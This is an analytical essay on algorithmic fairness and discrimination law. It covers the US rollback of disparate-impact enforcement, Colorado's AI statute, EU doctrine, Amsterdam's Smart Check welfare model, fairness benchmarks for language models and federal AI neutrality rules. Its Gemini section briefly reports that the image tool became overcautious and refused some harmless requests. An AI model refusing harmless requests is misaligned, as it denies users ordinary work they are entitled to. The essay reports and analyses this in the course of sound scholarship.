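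The statute also poses problems for the Office's reading. Title VII forbids employers to classify workers in ways that "otherwise adversely affect" their status because of race, and the Supreme Court has since identified that phrase as the textual basis for *Griggs*. In 1991, Congress also directed courts to treat alternatives according to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*. The Office cites *Wards Cove*, among other decisions, for its demand that alternatives be equally effective. The same demand appears in a 1988 opinion, but only four justices joined that part.

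*Griggs* is a difficult case for the view that disparate impact is only evidence of bad intent, because the workers won even though the courts had found no such intent. The Office replies that this finding was doubtful, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs and introduced its new tests on the day Title VII took effect.

The Office maintains that even a race-neutral rule is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. On that view, the bank's lottery would be unlawful if the bank adopted it to help group B, but lawful if the bank adopted it to learn how low scorers repay. The Office bases this view partly on Justice Samuel Alito's dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a case about school admissions, and *Ricci* seems to leave designers more room. A bank that compares models to find one that excludes fewer people in B can't be sure which view judges would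 take.

### What federal agencies have stopped enforcing

Other agencies had already begun to change their rules. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that bans racial discrimination in programmes receiving federal money. The Transportation Department announced the same step on June 10, 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), Secretary Sean Duffy said the department's regulations would now prohibit only intentional discrimination.

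The Education Department followed on July 23 with a rule that took effect immediately, without public comment. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the old standard had mattered most for school discipline, because schools suspend and expel black students more often than others. The Health Department also issued a final rule in 2026, which KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers.

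The main change for lending came on April 22, 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended the regulation that implements ECOA. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* explains that the bureau removed the "effects test" and declared that the act does not recognize disparate-impact liability. The bureau also ended one way a bank might lawfully have used separate rules. Lenders may still run special-purpose credit programmes for groups that would otherwise struggle to borrow, but they may no longer define those groups by race, colour, national origin or sex. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* argues that the new rule practically eliminates such programmes at for-profit lenders.

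The FTC, which also enforces ECOA, announced in its August statement that it would no longer bring any disparate-impact claims. It had already dropped a discrimination claim against the car dealer Asbury Automotive because it lacked evidence of disparate treatment. It also gave up its earlier majority's broader theory that discrimination is an "unfair" business practice. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, had wanted to use that theory against discriminatory algorithms throughout the economy. The FTC still promises to pursue lenders who intentionally treat people differently.

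The EEOC has stopped pursuing disparate-impact complaints itself, but its withdrawal is not yet complete. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) records that the commission cancelled two older documents on June 30. In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, as Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes a further proposal to withdraw the commission's decades-old hiring guidelines, which has been sent to the White House for review. If the proposal takes effect, the four-fifths rule will lose its official standing at the EEOC, though judges and experts could still use it.

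### What statutes and private suits still allow

None of these decisions repeals a statute. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out that Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII and that neither an agency nor the president can remove it. The June opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Christopher Patrick, an employment lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, says that workers can still bring their own suits against employers and that courts continue to cite the 1978 guidelines.

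How much the change matters therefore varies from one field to another:

| Field | Federal enforcement of disparate impact | Can a private person sue over it? |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs (Title VII) | The EEOC has stopped | Yes, under the 1991 amendments |
| Housing and mortgages (Fair Housing Act) | Low priority since April 2025 | Yes, under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling |
| Other loans (ECOA) | The CFPB and FTC have stopped | Disputed |
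| Schools, hospitals and transport with federal money (Title VI) | The departments have repealed their rules | No, since a 2001 Supreme Court ruling |

The loss is greatest in the last row. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private people cannot sue to enforce disparate-impact regulations under Title VI. Only federal departments could enforce them, so once the regulations are gone, there is no federal remedy left for unintended effects. A hospital algorithm like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which predicted cost instead of illness, could disadvantage black patients without anyone intending it.

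Whether a refused borrower in group B can bring a disparate-impact claim depends partly on the kind of loan. If she wanted a mortgage, she can sue under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court allowed such claims in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), but said that a statistical gap alone is not enough. If she wanted a car loan, she must rely on ECOA. Some courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under that act, but the FTC argues that they never applied the 2015 test, which depends on whether a statute's wording refers to the effects of an action. A second opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, dated June 12, 2026, agrees with the FTC. Judges do not have to follow either. Fair housing groups sued the CFPB over its new rule in May.

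Even where the law still allows a claim, it is harder for a worker to bring one without the agencies. A worker rejected by a hiring program usually doesn't know how many others it rejected or what groups they belonged to, and she may not know that a program was involved. An agency can demand an employer's records before it brings a case, but a private claimant generally has to file a lawsuit first. On the Office's reading, she would also have to identify the particular practice responsible, which is harder if a model combines hundreds of features.

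### The civil rights reply

The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* disputes the administration's description of the law. The Center argues that Title VII prohibits unjustified barriers, not unequal numbers, and that removing a barrier helps everyone it kept out. If an employer stops rejecting people over late student loan payments that have nothing to do with the job, white men with poor credit also benefit. The Center also warns that employers who follow the Office's opinion do so at their own risk.

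In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Charlotte Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, applies the argument to hiring software. She describes women who had applied to be truck drivers. Many had done the work before, but the company rejected them because of a test that it had no evidence was related to the job. The EEOC obtained a settlement for them in 2021. In her view, the same rule gives employers a reason to check whether an AI tool predicts performance before they use it to reject people.

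Both sides appeal to merit. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that businesses would now be able to hire based on performance when the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* announced the June opinion. Burrows replies, in effect, that an employer can't know it is hiring based on performance until somebody has validated its hiring test. She is right about tools that nobody has validated, like the video-scoring programs that Narayanan criticizes. The Department has a better case where an employer has good evidence for a test but expects to spend years defending it in court.

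The Office and Burrows also disagree about *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision on voting districts. The Court read part of the Voting Rights Act to impose liability only where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination, and the Office applies the same reading to Title VII. Burrows answers that the case concerned a district deliberately drawn based on race, while Title VII's rule on disparate impact is neutral and protects every group.

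The strongest civil rights argument about algorithms is that there may be no discriminatory intention for a court to find. The FTC maintains that disparate-treatment law is sufficient because judges have long experience of spotting invented excuses for discrimination. That experience helps when somebody is hiding a motive, but when a model learns from old records that people in certain neighbourhoods default more often, there may be no motive in either the model or its builders. Someone who accepts the anticlassification theory can reply that the people affected are then unlucky but not wronged, while someone who accepts the antisubordination theory will think the case shows why the law needs a rule about effects.

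### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

States can make their own rules, and Colorado went furthest. Its 2024 law, Senate Bill 24-205, covered "high-risk" AI systems used in important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. Companies that built or used these systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The law defined this as unlawful differential treatment *or impact* that disfavours people because of race, sex, age, disability or several other traits, so it covered both complaints against the bank.

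The definition also made an exception for using a system to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. This exception follows naturally from the antisubordination theory. Under the anticlassification theory, it is a double standard because the state would discourage some racial disparities while allowing companies to pursue others deliberately.

The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 after complaints from industry. In April 2026 xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block it. It argued mainly that the law violated freedom of speech, because developers would have to alter their systems' output to suit the state's views about discrimination. The argument has some force for a chatbot that answers questions about politics or history. It is weaker for a credit score, because refusing a loan is a business decision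 of a kind that discrimination law has regulated for decades.

The court never had to decide whether the law as a whole was valid. In May 2026 legislators repealed it and enacted a replacement, which takes effect in January 2027. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by the law firm Mintz, stresses that the new law is in some ways broader. It covers any technology that turns personal data into scores, rankings or recommendations and materially influences an important decision, even if a human makes the final choice. But its duties are of a different kind:

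| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Reasonable care to prevent discriminatory treatment or impact | No equivalent duty |
| Checks and records | Risk programme and regular impact assessments by users | Developers document uses, data and limits |
| Notice | Tell people that a system is in use | Tell people that a system is in use |
| Reasons | Give the main reasons for an adverse decision | Explain how the system contributed |
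| Correction and appeal | Correct wrong data; human review where feasible | Correct wrong data; meaningful human review |

Colorado kept most of the procedural rights but dropped the duty about results. From January, if the bank refuses a person in group B, she will learn that an algorithm contributed to the decision, and she can have errors corrected and ask a human to reconsider. If her record is accurate and the reviewer agrees with the score, she will have no further complaint under this law, whatever the bank's ratio is. The state's general discrimination laws still apply to the result.

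Telling people why they were refused may be a reasonable compromise in a country where people disagree about disparate impact, since nearly every theory of justice supports it. But it leaves much of the work of challenging refusals to applicants, and the two groups may not appeal equally often.

Federal opposition has continued anyway. The 2025 executive order told the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a July 2026 federal proposal on the supposed ideology of AI systems singled out Colorado's 2024 law, although the state had already repealed it.

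### Accurate but unlawful prices in Europe

European Union law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait such as sex or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, even unintentionally, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

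The word "necessary" gives European judges more scope than the Office of Legal Counsel would leave American ones. If the bank could reach nearly as many good borrowers by adding rent records, a European judge might find that its present model is not necessary, even if the records cost a little more. The judge would consider whether the benefit to the bank is proportionate to the disadvantage for group B.

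Direct discrimination is harder to justify than indirect discrimination, and in some fields a company cannot justify it by showing that its statistics are accurate. A 2004 EU directive required insurers to charge men and women the same, but let governments make exceptions where reliable statistics showed that sex strongly affected risk. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged the exception. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down, with effect from December 21, 2012, because an exception with no time limit worked against the directive's goal of equal treatment.

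Suppose young men cost a car insurer €600 a year on average and young women €400, and the insurer has equal numbers of each. Separate prices of €600 and €400 would match the expected costs. After the ruling, if the insurer has no other information about its customers, it must charge everyone €500. This is €100 too low for the average man and €100 too high for the average woman, so the price is no longer calibrated within groups. The Court gave up calibration to keep blindness, which raises the price for women in this example. Hedden, who would rather give up blindness, would presumably regret this.

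The ruling still lets insurers use information associated with sex. The European Commission's 2011 guidelines allow factors that affect risk in their own right, such as the size of a car's engine, even if men tend to drive more powerful cars. An insurer that finds enough of these factors may end up with prices close to the old ones. A customer could still challenge a factor as indirect discrimination, and the insurer would have to justify it.

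European law also limits separate rules that favour a disadvantaged group. Governments may allow "positive action", but in *Kalanke* (1995) the Court rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in departments where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because employers had to consider each man's individual circumstances. A fixed lower cut-off for group B looks more like the rule in *Kalanke* and, unlike either German rule, would favour people with lower scores.

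### Using sensitive data to look for bias

A developer usually needs to know who belongs to an ethnic group to find out whether a model disadvantages it. EU data protection law restricts the use of information about ethnic origin, religion, health and some other matters, so a careful company might be unable to check its own system.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes a narrow exception for developers of high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring. They may use specially protected data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including artificial data, would not be good enough. They must also limit who has access, keep the data from other organizations, record why they needed them, and delete them once the bias is corrected or the permitted storage period ends. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the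 permission to other AI systems. Sex is not on the list of specially protected data, so an audit for sex discrimination faces fewer obstacles.

The exception lets the bank measure the gap between A and B, but it does not permit the bank to lend by group if it finds one. The bank could use what it learns to remove a misleading feature or collect better records. If it added points to the score of everyone in B, however, it would again have to defend itself against a claim of direct discrimination.

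### Why the European test resists a formula

European judges have never settled on an equivalent of the four-fifths rule, as Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell found when they studied decisions of the Court of Justice and of national courts for *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021). Judges decide case by case which group to examine, whom to compare it with, how large a disadvantage must be and what evidence can prove it, and they often rely on common sense instead of statistics.

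A British case from 1999, *Seymour-Smith*, shows how flexible the test is. Employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job, a condition that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.89, which would pass the four-fifths rule. The Court of Justice thought the gap did not look large enough, but added that a smaller one could count if it persisted for a long time, which a ratio taken at a single moment cannot show.

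Wachter and her colleagues think much of this flexibility is deliberate, because it lets judges consider what is at stake and how society changes. They also see that it works badly for algorithms. A ban on headscarves will plainly affect mostly Muslim women, but a model may disadvantage people through combinations of features that no judge would think of, and the people affected may never notice.

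They therefore propose a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity, that companies could report and judges could interpret. It compares a group's share of the people refused with its share of the people accepted, first overall and then among people who are alike in some relevant respect. Group B makes up 400 of the bank's 600 refusals (67%) and 200 of its 600 loans (33%), which is a large disparity. There is no disparity among people with the same score, because they all receive the same decision, but there might be some among people with the same income.

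The statistic doesn't show which of these comparisons is right, so the judge must decide. Comparing people with equal scores clears the bank if its scores fairly measure who will repay, but hides the injury if group B's scores are low because the bank once charged the group unfair interest.

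## What happened when a definition was put to work

A judge can decide after the fact whether a disparity matters, but a public agency that builds its own model has to decide beforehand which disparity it will try to remove. Amsterdam made that decision more openly than most. Between 2019 and 2023 the city designed and tested Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation, and it let Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* examine the results.

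### A model for checking welfare applications

Amsterdam's officials had reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and, over six years, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The scandal brought the government down in 2021.

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes. Applicants may meanwhile have to wait for money they badly need. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted an algorithm, Smart Check, to take over the first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of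 the cases it investigated, save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label that the city admitted its staff applied subjectively. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. According to the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, one employee then decided whether the flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third decided whether to pay.

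### An equal share of wrongful investigations

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares the first version of the model's treatment of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under four definitions:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants (statistical parity) | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
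| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of people with sound applications (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

As with COMPAS, which group does worse depends on the denominator. Non-Dutch applicants do worse on three of the measures, but Dutch applicants do worse on the false discovery rate, which is one half of predictive parity.

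The city chose the third measure, reasoning that an investigation harms people who have done nothing wrong, so every group should carry the same share of that burden. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure was about the model's efficiency and did not account for the effect on vulnerable groups.

Equal false positive shares do not guarantee equal false positive rates, though the two measures are easy to confuse. The figures in the table imply that about 53 of every 100 Dutch applicants had sound applications, compared with about 40 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants. Suppose the city had flagged 40% of each group, and 35% of the flags in each group had been wrong. It would then have wrongly flagged 14% of each group, satisfying its own definition as well as statistical parity and equal false discovery rates. But a Dutch applicant with a sound application would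 have had a 26% chance of being flagged (14 out of 53), compared with 35% for a non-Dutch applicant with a sound application (14 out of 40).

So the definition protects groups better than it protects the honest people in them. In Baumann and colleagues' terms, the benefit is freedom from wrongful investigation, the pattern is equality, and the comparison includes every applicant, whether or not her application was sound. Someone who thinks only people with sound applications have a claim to that benefit should compare false positive rates instead. The definition also doesn't limit the total number of wrongful investigations, so a city could satisfy it by wrongly investigating more Dutch people.

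### Changing the weight of old cases

Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's own measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

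The city then tested its caseworkers in the same way, which agencies rarely do. They were also biased, but in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch citizens more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each old case counted in training. Suppose the records cover 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom submitted faulty applications, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. If each faulty Western application counts as 1.25 cases and each faulty non-Western one as 0.83, both groups appear to have 50. The weights are reversed for sound applications, so each Western one counts as 0.83 and each non-Western one as 1.25. The model then learns from records in which nationality has no connection with errors.

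This amounts to the assumption that Friedler and colleagues call "we're all equal". Acting on it corrects a distortion if investigators had judged non-Western applicants too harshly, but creates one if the difference was real. The test of the caseworkers gives little support to the idea that investigators were too harsh. However, that test concerned whom the caseworkers flagged, and the training labels came from the investigations that followed.

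The correction worked on the city's measure, making the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other people also grew, and the city had not checked whether applicants had children.

Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, which is too strong. When base rates differ, some of the measures cannot be equal at the same time, but it doesn't follow that narrowing one gap always widens another. In the example above, three of the four gaps close at the same time.

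### The pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. (The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April to July according to the city's register entry.) The bias reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators, although the city had aimed to send fewer, and it was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding applications that needed a closer look.

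The model probably flagged so many people because its cut-off of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the cases in the training records were worth investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model that learns from such records will overestimate the risk among ordinary applicants. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but Lighthouse Reports could not find out why the bias had changed direction.

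These results show whom the model wrongly flagged, at least according to investigators. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists had to rely on totals that officials calculated, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier figures. The results don't show whether the city had chosen the right definition, because the model failed to meet that definition in use and nobody learned how applicants would have fared under a model that met it.

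In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to defend an algorithm with "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

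The register entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, lists the model as "out of use". It still includes more equal treatment and better accuracy than the staff's among the model's advantages.

### What the city owed its applicants

The strongest opposition came from the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of welfare recipients and their advocates. City staff presented the plan to the Council in autumn 2021. In response to the Council's comments, they used fewer variables and dropped age, but in March 2022 the Council called for the experiment to end because of its effect on citizens' fundamental rights. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. If the pilot's applications were typical, the city scored about 1,550 people who were not committing fraud to look for about 50 who were. The city could answer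 that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt when they have to repay benefits.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that correcting for nationality could leave a hard-to-detect bias against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. His more basic objection was that a city should not use data about past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

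Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, was uneasy about the decision to stop it because that sent applicants back to a process the city knew was biased.

None of them cited a philosopher, but their positions come close to views that philosophers have defended:

| Who | Position | Closest view of justice |
|---|---|---|
| The city's designers | Wrongful investigations should fall equally on every group | Equality of outcome, applied to a burden |
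| Participation Council | The city should not treat all applicants as suspects to catch a few | Equal standing, and limits on what a state may do to anyone |
| De Zwart | Data about the past cannot justify suspicion of a person now | Respect for people as free, as in Schultz's argument |
| De Zwart, on unclaimed benefits | Use prediction to help people who are missing out | Need |
| Berkers | Compare the model with the caseworkers it would replace | Non-ideal theory |

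The city and the Participation Council were therefore arguing about different things. A perfectly even spread of wrongful investigations would have met the designers' standard without answering the council's complaint. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, said that she and her colleagues had always considered the old system discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living and with its distrust of recipients.

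Berkers's point is harder for the city to answer. In the pilot, the model was biased against women and Dutch citizens, the same groups that caseworkers wrongly flagged more often. An egalitarian who cared only about how the burden was distributed would want to know whether the model's bias was larger than the caseworkers'. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city could not compare them because the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. But there was a good case for stopping that did not depend on any definition of fairness. A utilitarian would reject a system that investigates more people and is hardly better at finding errors, because it does extra harm for almost no benefit.

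### Why group measures don't fit language models

Amsterdam at least had one decision, one cut-off and a known set of applicants. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has none of these, since the same model may edit an email, answer a medical question and rank job applicants within a few minutes. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) examines the standard ideas of fairness one by one and argues that each either makes no sense for such a system or is impossible to achieve in practice.

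Blindness is impossible because developers train these models on huge amounts of ordinary text, which is full of information about sex, race, religion and origin. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Alice, who found a trip to South America easy because she had grown up in Portugal. If a developer changed "Portugal" to "a country", the reader could no longer guess that Alice went to Brazil and spoke the language. Models can also infer a writer's age, sex and location from details she never meant to reveal.

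The group measures have to be calculated for a particular population, and a general-purpose model doesn't have one. Suppose a model screens loan applicants, and in every group it approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of the people who would not. In a town where half of each group would repay, 80% of the approved applicants in each group repay, so the model satisfies both equalized odds and predictive parity. In a second town, 60% of one group and 40% of the other would repay. The model has the same error rates there, but it fails predictive parity because 86% of approved applicants in the first group repay, compared with 73% in the second.

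Different tasks also call for different information. A lender should perhaps ignore an applicant's sex, but a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant. Removing such information can make a model fair in one setting but useless or dangerous in another. Individual fairness has the same problem, because nobody has a measure of similarity that works for loans, diagnoses and emails alike. And if a company links two models that are each fair on their own, the combined system may be unfair.

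This impossibility differs in kind from the one Kleinberg and colleagues proved. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they have not developed their claims mathematically, that someone may invent a framework better suited to these models, and that they have not measured how far a model could partly satisfy the existing ones. Their conclusion also applies only to the general-purpose model. If the bank in the lending example used a chatbot to score its 1,200 applicants, it would have groups, decisions and outcomes, and could calculate every measure. For this reason, Anthis and colleagues recommend tests for particular uses, and they want developers to share information about how people use their models so that outsiders can run such tests.

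### When a model should tell groups apart

Many tests of language models avoid these difficulties by changing a person's race or sex in a question and counting any change in the answer as bias. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 sets of fairness tests and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by never distinguishing between groups. They argue that treating groups identically is often a mistake. An employer who bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap, and a synagogue may sometimes consider religion when it hires.

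They wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Four sets are about facts, such as which religious group has the stronger claim to asylum from a given country. The other four are about values, such as which of two assumptions about people would do more harm. In each set, 1,000 questions call for distinguishing between groups and 1,000 call for treating them alike. Let *A* be the number of questions of the first kind that a model gets right, and *W* the number of the second kind on which it wrongly picks out a group. The two scores are:

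difference awareness = *A* / 1,000

contextual awareness = *A* / (*A* + *W*)

Random guessing scores about one third on both measures. Suppose a model has an *A* of 700 and a *W* of 300, and so scores 0.7 on both. If its developer tells it to look for differences, *A* might rise to 900 and *W* to 600. Difference awareness would rise to 0.9, but contextual awareness would fall to 0.6, because the model would also make more distinctions where it shouldn't.

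In late 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, GPT-4 and Claude families. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored between 0.95 and 1 on popular older fairness tests but seldom reached 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructions to be unbiased usually made difference awareness worse. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would, after such instructions, answer that neither sex was. Instructions to pay more attention to differences had the effect described in the example above.

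Developers have since released far more capable models, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones. Multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to how a model writes a reference or sorts CVs. The finding about instructions probably matters most for anyone deploying a model, because "be unbiased" is easy to add and pushes the model towards blindness, which is only one view of fairness.

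The tests cannot show that blindness is the wrong view, because Wang and colleagues had to decide what counts as correct on the value questions. On the factual questions, a model that ignores a real difference is mistaken. But one set of value questions asks whether there should be a greater effort to recruit people from a certain group into an occupation, with "no additional effort" as one of the options. Wang and colleagues mark that option wrong in half of those questions. Supporters of the antisubordination theory could accept this, but supporters of the anticlassification theory would say that a model that chose it was right and the test was wrong. Wang and colleagues openly cite Rawls's difference principle as a guide, invite users to choose the sets that match their own values, and advise against averaging the eight scores.

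### Gemini's historical pictures

In February 2024 Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot, and the model applied a rule about groups where it didn't belong. Users who asked for soldiers or political leaders from European and American history received pictures of people of various races and both sexes, even when nearly all the real ones had been white men. Google stopped the tool from making pictures of people about three weeks after the launch.

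Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The tool had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the tool's responses had "shown bias", according to an NPR report published by Michigan Public (2024).

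The rule was reasonable for some requests. A user who asks for a picture of someone walking a dog has left the person's race open, and a tool that always drew white people would misrepresent the world. But a request for a historical figure has an answer that can be checked. The hardest requests fall in between. If 30% of chief executives were women and a user asked for ten pictures of chief executives, three women would match the facts and five would match an ideal of equality. Anthis and colleagues describe this as an open question for search engines. The episode shows that Google needed to separate these kinds of request, but it doesn't settle whether three or five is right.

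### A federal rule on neutrality

The image generator reappears in an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The order criticizes one major model, without naming Google, for changing the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires accurate answers to factual questions and honesty about uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

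People with almost any theory of justice could support the first principle, which would have ruled out the historical pictures. They could probably also agree about another of the order's examples, a model that would celebrate the achievements of every race except white people, because that is unequal treatment with no obvious justification.

The second principle is more contentious because of what the order counts as ideology. Its main example is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which it defines to include racial discrimination and the distortion of facts, but also the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Suppose an official asks a model why the bank lends to half as many people in group B as in group A. The model could answer that fewer people in B have high scores, and add that the bank once charged B unfair interest and that B's schools were worse. The first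 principle supports including those additional facts if they are true and relevant, but Young and Green use facts like these to argue that an injustice is structural. A model that always left them out would favour people who think justice is only about how the bank treats each applicant today, while one that always presented them as proof of injustice would favour the other side.

Many liberals think justice requires a state to be neutral between ideas of a good life, because citizens disagree about how to live. Neutrality between theories of justice is much harder to achieve, because any rule about when a model may treat races or sexes differently will agree with some theories and conflict with others. On the recruitment question in Wang and colleagues' tests, "no additional effort" is as political a position as its opposite. When someone wants an explanation, a model could describe both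 positions without taking sides, but if an employer asks it to rank 100 applicants, it has to rank them by some standard.

Defenders of the order can reply that it covers only what the government buys, and that vendors can meet the second principle by disclosing their instructions to the model and their test results. The order is therefore partly a rule about procedure, since disclosure lets a buyer see the judgments and decide whether to accept them. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, objects that companies will have to satisfy an agency's own definition of neutrality, and predicts that the order will promote censorship.

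The rules that carry out the order are less specific about ideology than the order itself. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and repeated the second principle without the order's reference to diversity programmes. Agencies may ask vendors for evidence such as a model's answers to matched pairs of political questions. Hickok (2026) criticizes these rules for letting vendors evaluate themselves. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon issued its own guidance supporting both principles in October 2026.

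The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, went further after companies objected to its drafts. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency's new contract clause drops the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" and asks vendors for "reasonable efforts" to make their models factual and objective. But the government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". If a model mentions past discrimination when an official asks about loan refusals, someone at the agency will have to decide whether that is ideology or part of an accurate answer.

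## Who should choose the definition

An official who tests a language model for ideology and a programmer who picks a fairness measure for a bank both have to take a view about justice, though neither was elected to do so. Engineers, domain experts, lawmakers and the people affected could each claim the right to choose a definition, and they would probably choose differently.

### Engineers, experts and lawmakers

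Engineers understand the measures, know which ones can be combined, and have to build something before anyone can test it. In *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, Wong accepts that they could choose the definition alone if everyone already agreed on what fairness meant. But people disagree about that, and better programming can't settle the disagreement. Following Narayanan, Wong notes that different measures serve different people, so an engineer who chooses predictive parity over equal error rates is putting the judge's interest before the defendant's.

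Domain experts know more about consequences. A loan officer may know what a default does to a family, and in the lending example the best rule for group B depends partly on that. But knowing how much each mistake hurts doesn't tell anyone how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain, and experts disagree about that too. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) cites a study in which child-welfare practitioners who helped define fairness criteria held widely differing views.

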